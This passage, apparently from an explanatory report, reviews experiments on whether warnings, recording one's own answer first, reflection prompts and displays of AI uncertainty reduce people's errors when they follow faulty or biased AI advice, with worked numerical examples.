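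The evidence that warnings reduce errors is stronger when all the experiments are considered together than in the third alone. In every experiment, warned participants made fewer errors than unwarned participants after the advice stopped. Pooling the published averages gives a reduction of about 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 6 to 17. The reduction while people had the advice was about 11 points, although it varied more between experiments. The warnings had no clear effect on how people classified evenly split samples, where they had also picked up the AI's bias.

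In the first experiment, the warning did no visible harm, since students did equally well with or without it on samples where the AI was right. But they could do this task almost perfectly without help. A real novice would do worse by following good advice less often. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the novice follows the assistant 90% of the time. Suppose a general warning lowers this to 80%, while a more specific one lists the 80 cases the assistant gets wrong, and the novice decides those alone.

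| Warning | Errors on the 80 affected cases | Errors on the other 920 | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 28 | 102 |
| General | 69 | 55 | 124 |
| Names the kind of case | 24 | 28 | 52 |

The general warning prevents 5 or 6 errors and causes about 28. The specific warning halves the total number of errors, but it works only if developers have found the error and the novice recognizes the cases it affects. Vicente and Matute's results also show why knowing the error rate alone doesn't help much. In their first experiment, the students who received no information about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22%, close to the true figure of 17%, and they followed its bad advice the most.

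Warnings can also backfire. Vicente and Matute describe a study by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people trust a fair model less.

### Deciding first, reflecting and seeing uncertainty

Some systems could ask users to record their own answer before showing the assistant's. This doesn't prevent users from following bad advice. All participants in the skin lesion study gave a first diagnosis, and faulty advice still lowered their accuracy. It doesn't prevent bias transmission either, since people in the face experiment always answered first and still gradually adopted the network's bias. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so answering first may have reduced the harm. Participants could still benefit from good advice after answering first.

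A novice's own first answer is more useful for choosing what to check. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the novice and the assistant disagree on 332 of 1,000 cases, including 56 of the assistant's 80 errors. At half an hour per check, looking up every disagreement would take 166 hours, or about three hours per error found, compared with more than six when checking at random. This excludes the time the novice spends on the 1,000 first answers. If the novice asks a senior colleague who shares the error instead of looking for independent evidence, the checks would find none of the 56.

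Prompting people to think again has a similar weakness. A novice who is right 70% of the time benefits only if the prompt makes them reject wrong answers about five times as often as right ones, and a general reminder to be careful doesn't help them tell the two apart. Prompts about a particular risk are more useful. Telling the freelance developers to store passwords securely helped, though some developers in another study accepted an insecure suggestion even after a warning about it.

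Showing users the AI's uncertainty has had mixed results. Seeing probabilities for all seven possible diagnoses helped people diagnose skin lesions, but seeing the AI's confidence did not help medical students learn the hidden criterion.

Showing uncertainty can mislead novices when experts share an error. An assistant could show what share of experts would give each answer, which would at least reveal that they disagree. But in the example of 100 experts and two questions, 40 experts supported the right answer to the first question, and 60 supported the wrong answer to the second. A novice who judged answers by how many experts supported them would trust the wrong answer more than the right one.
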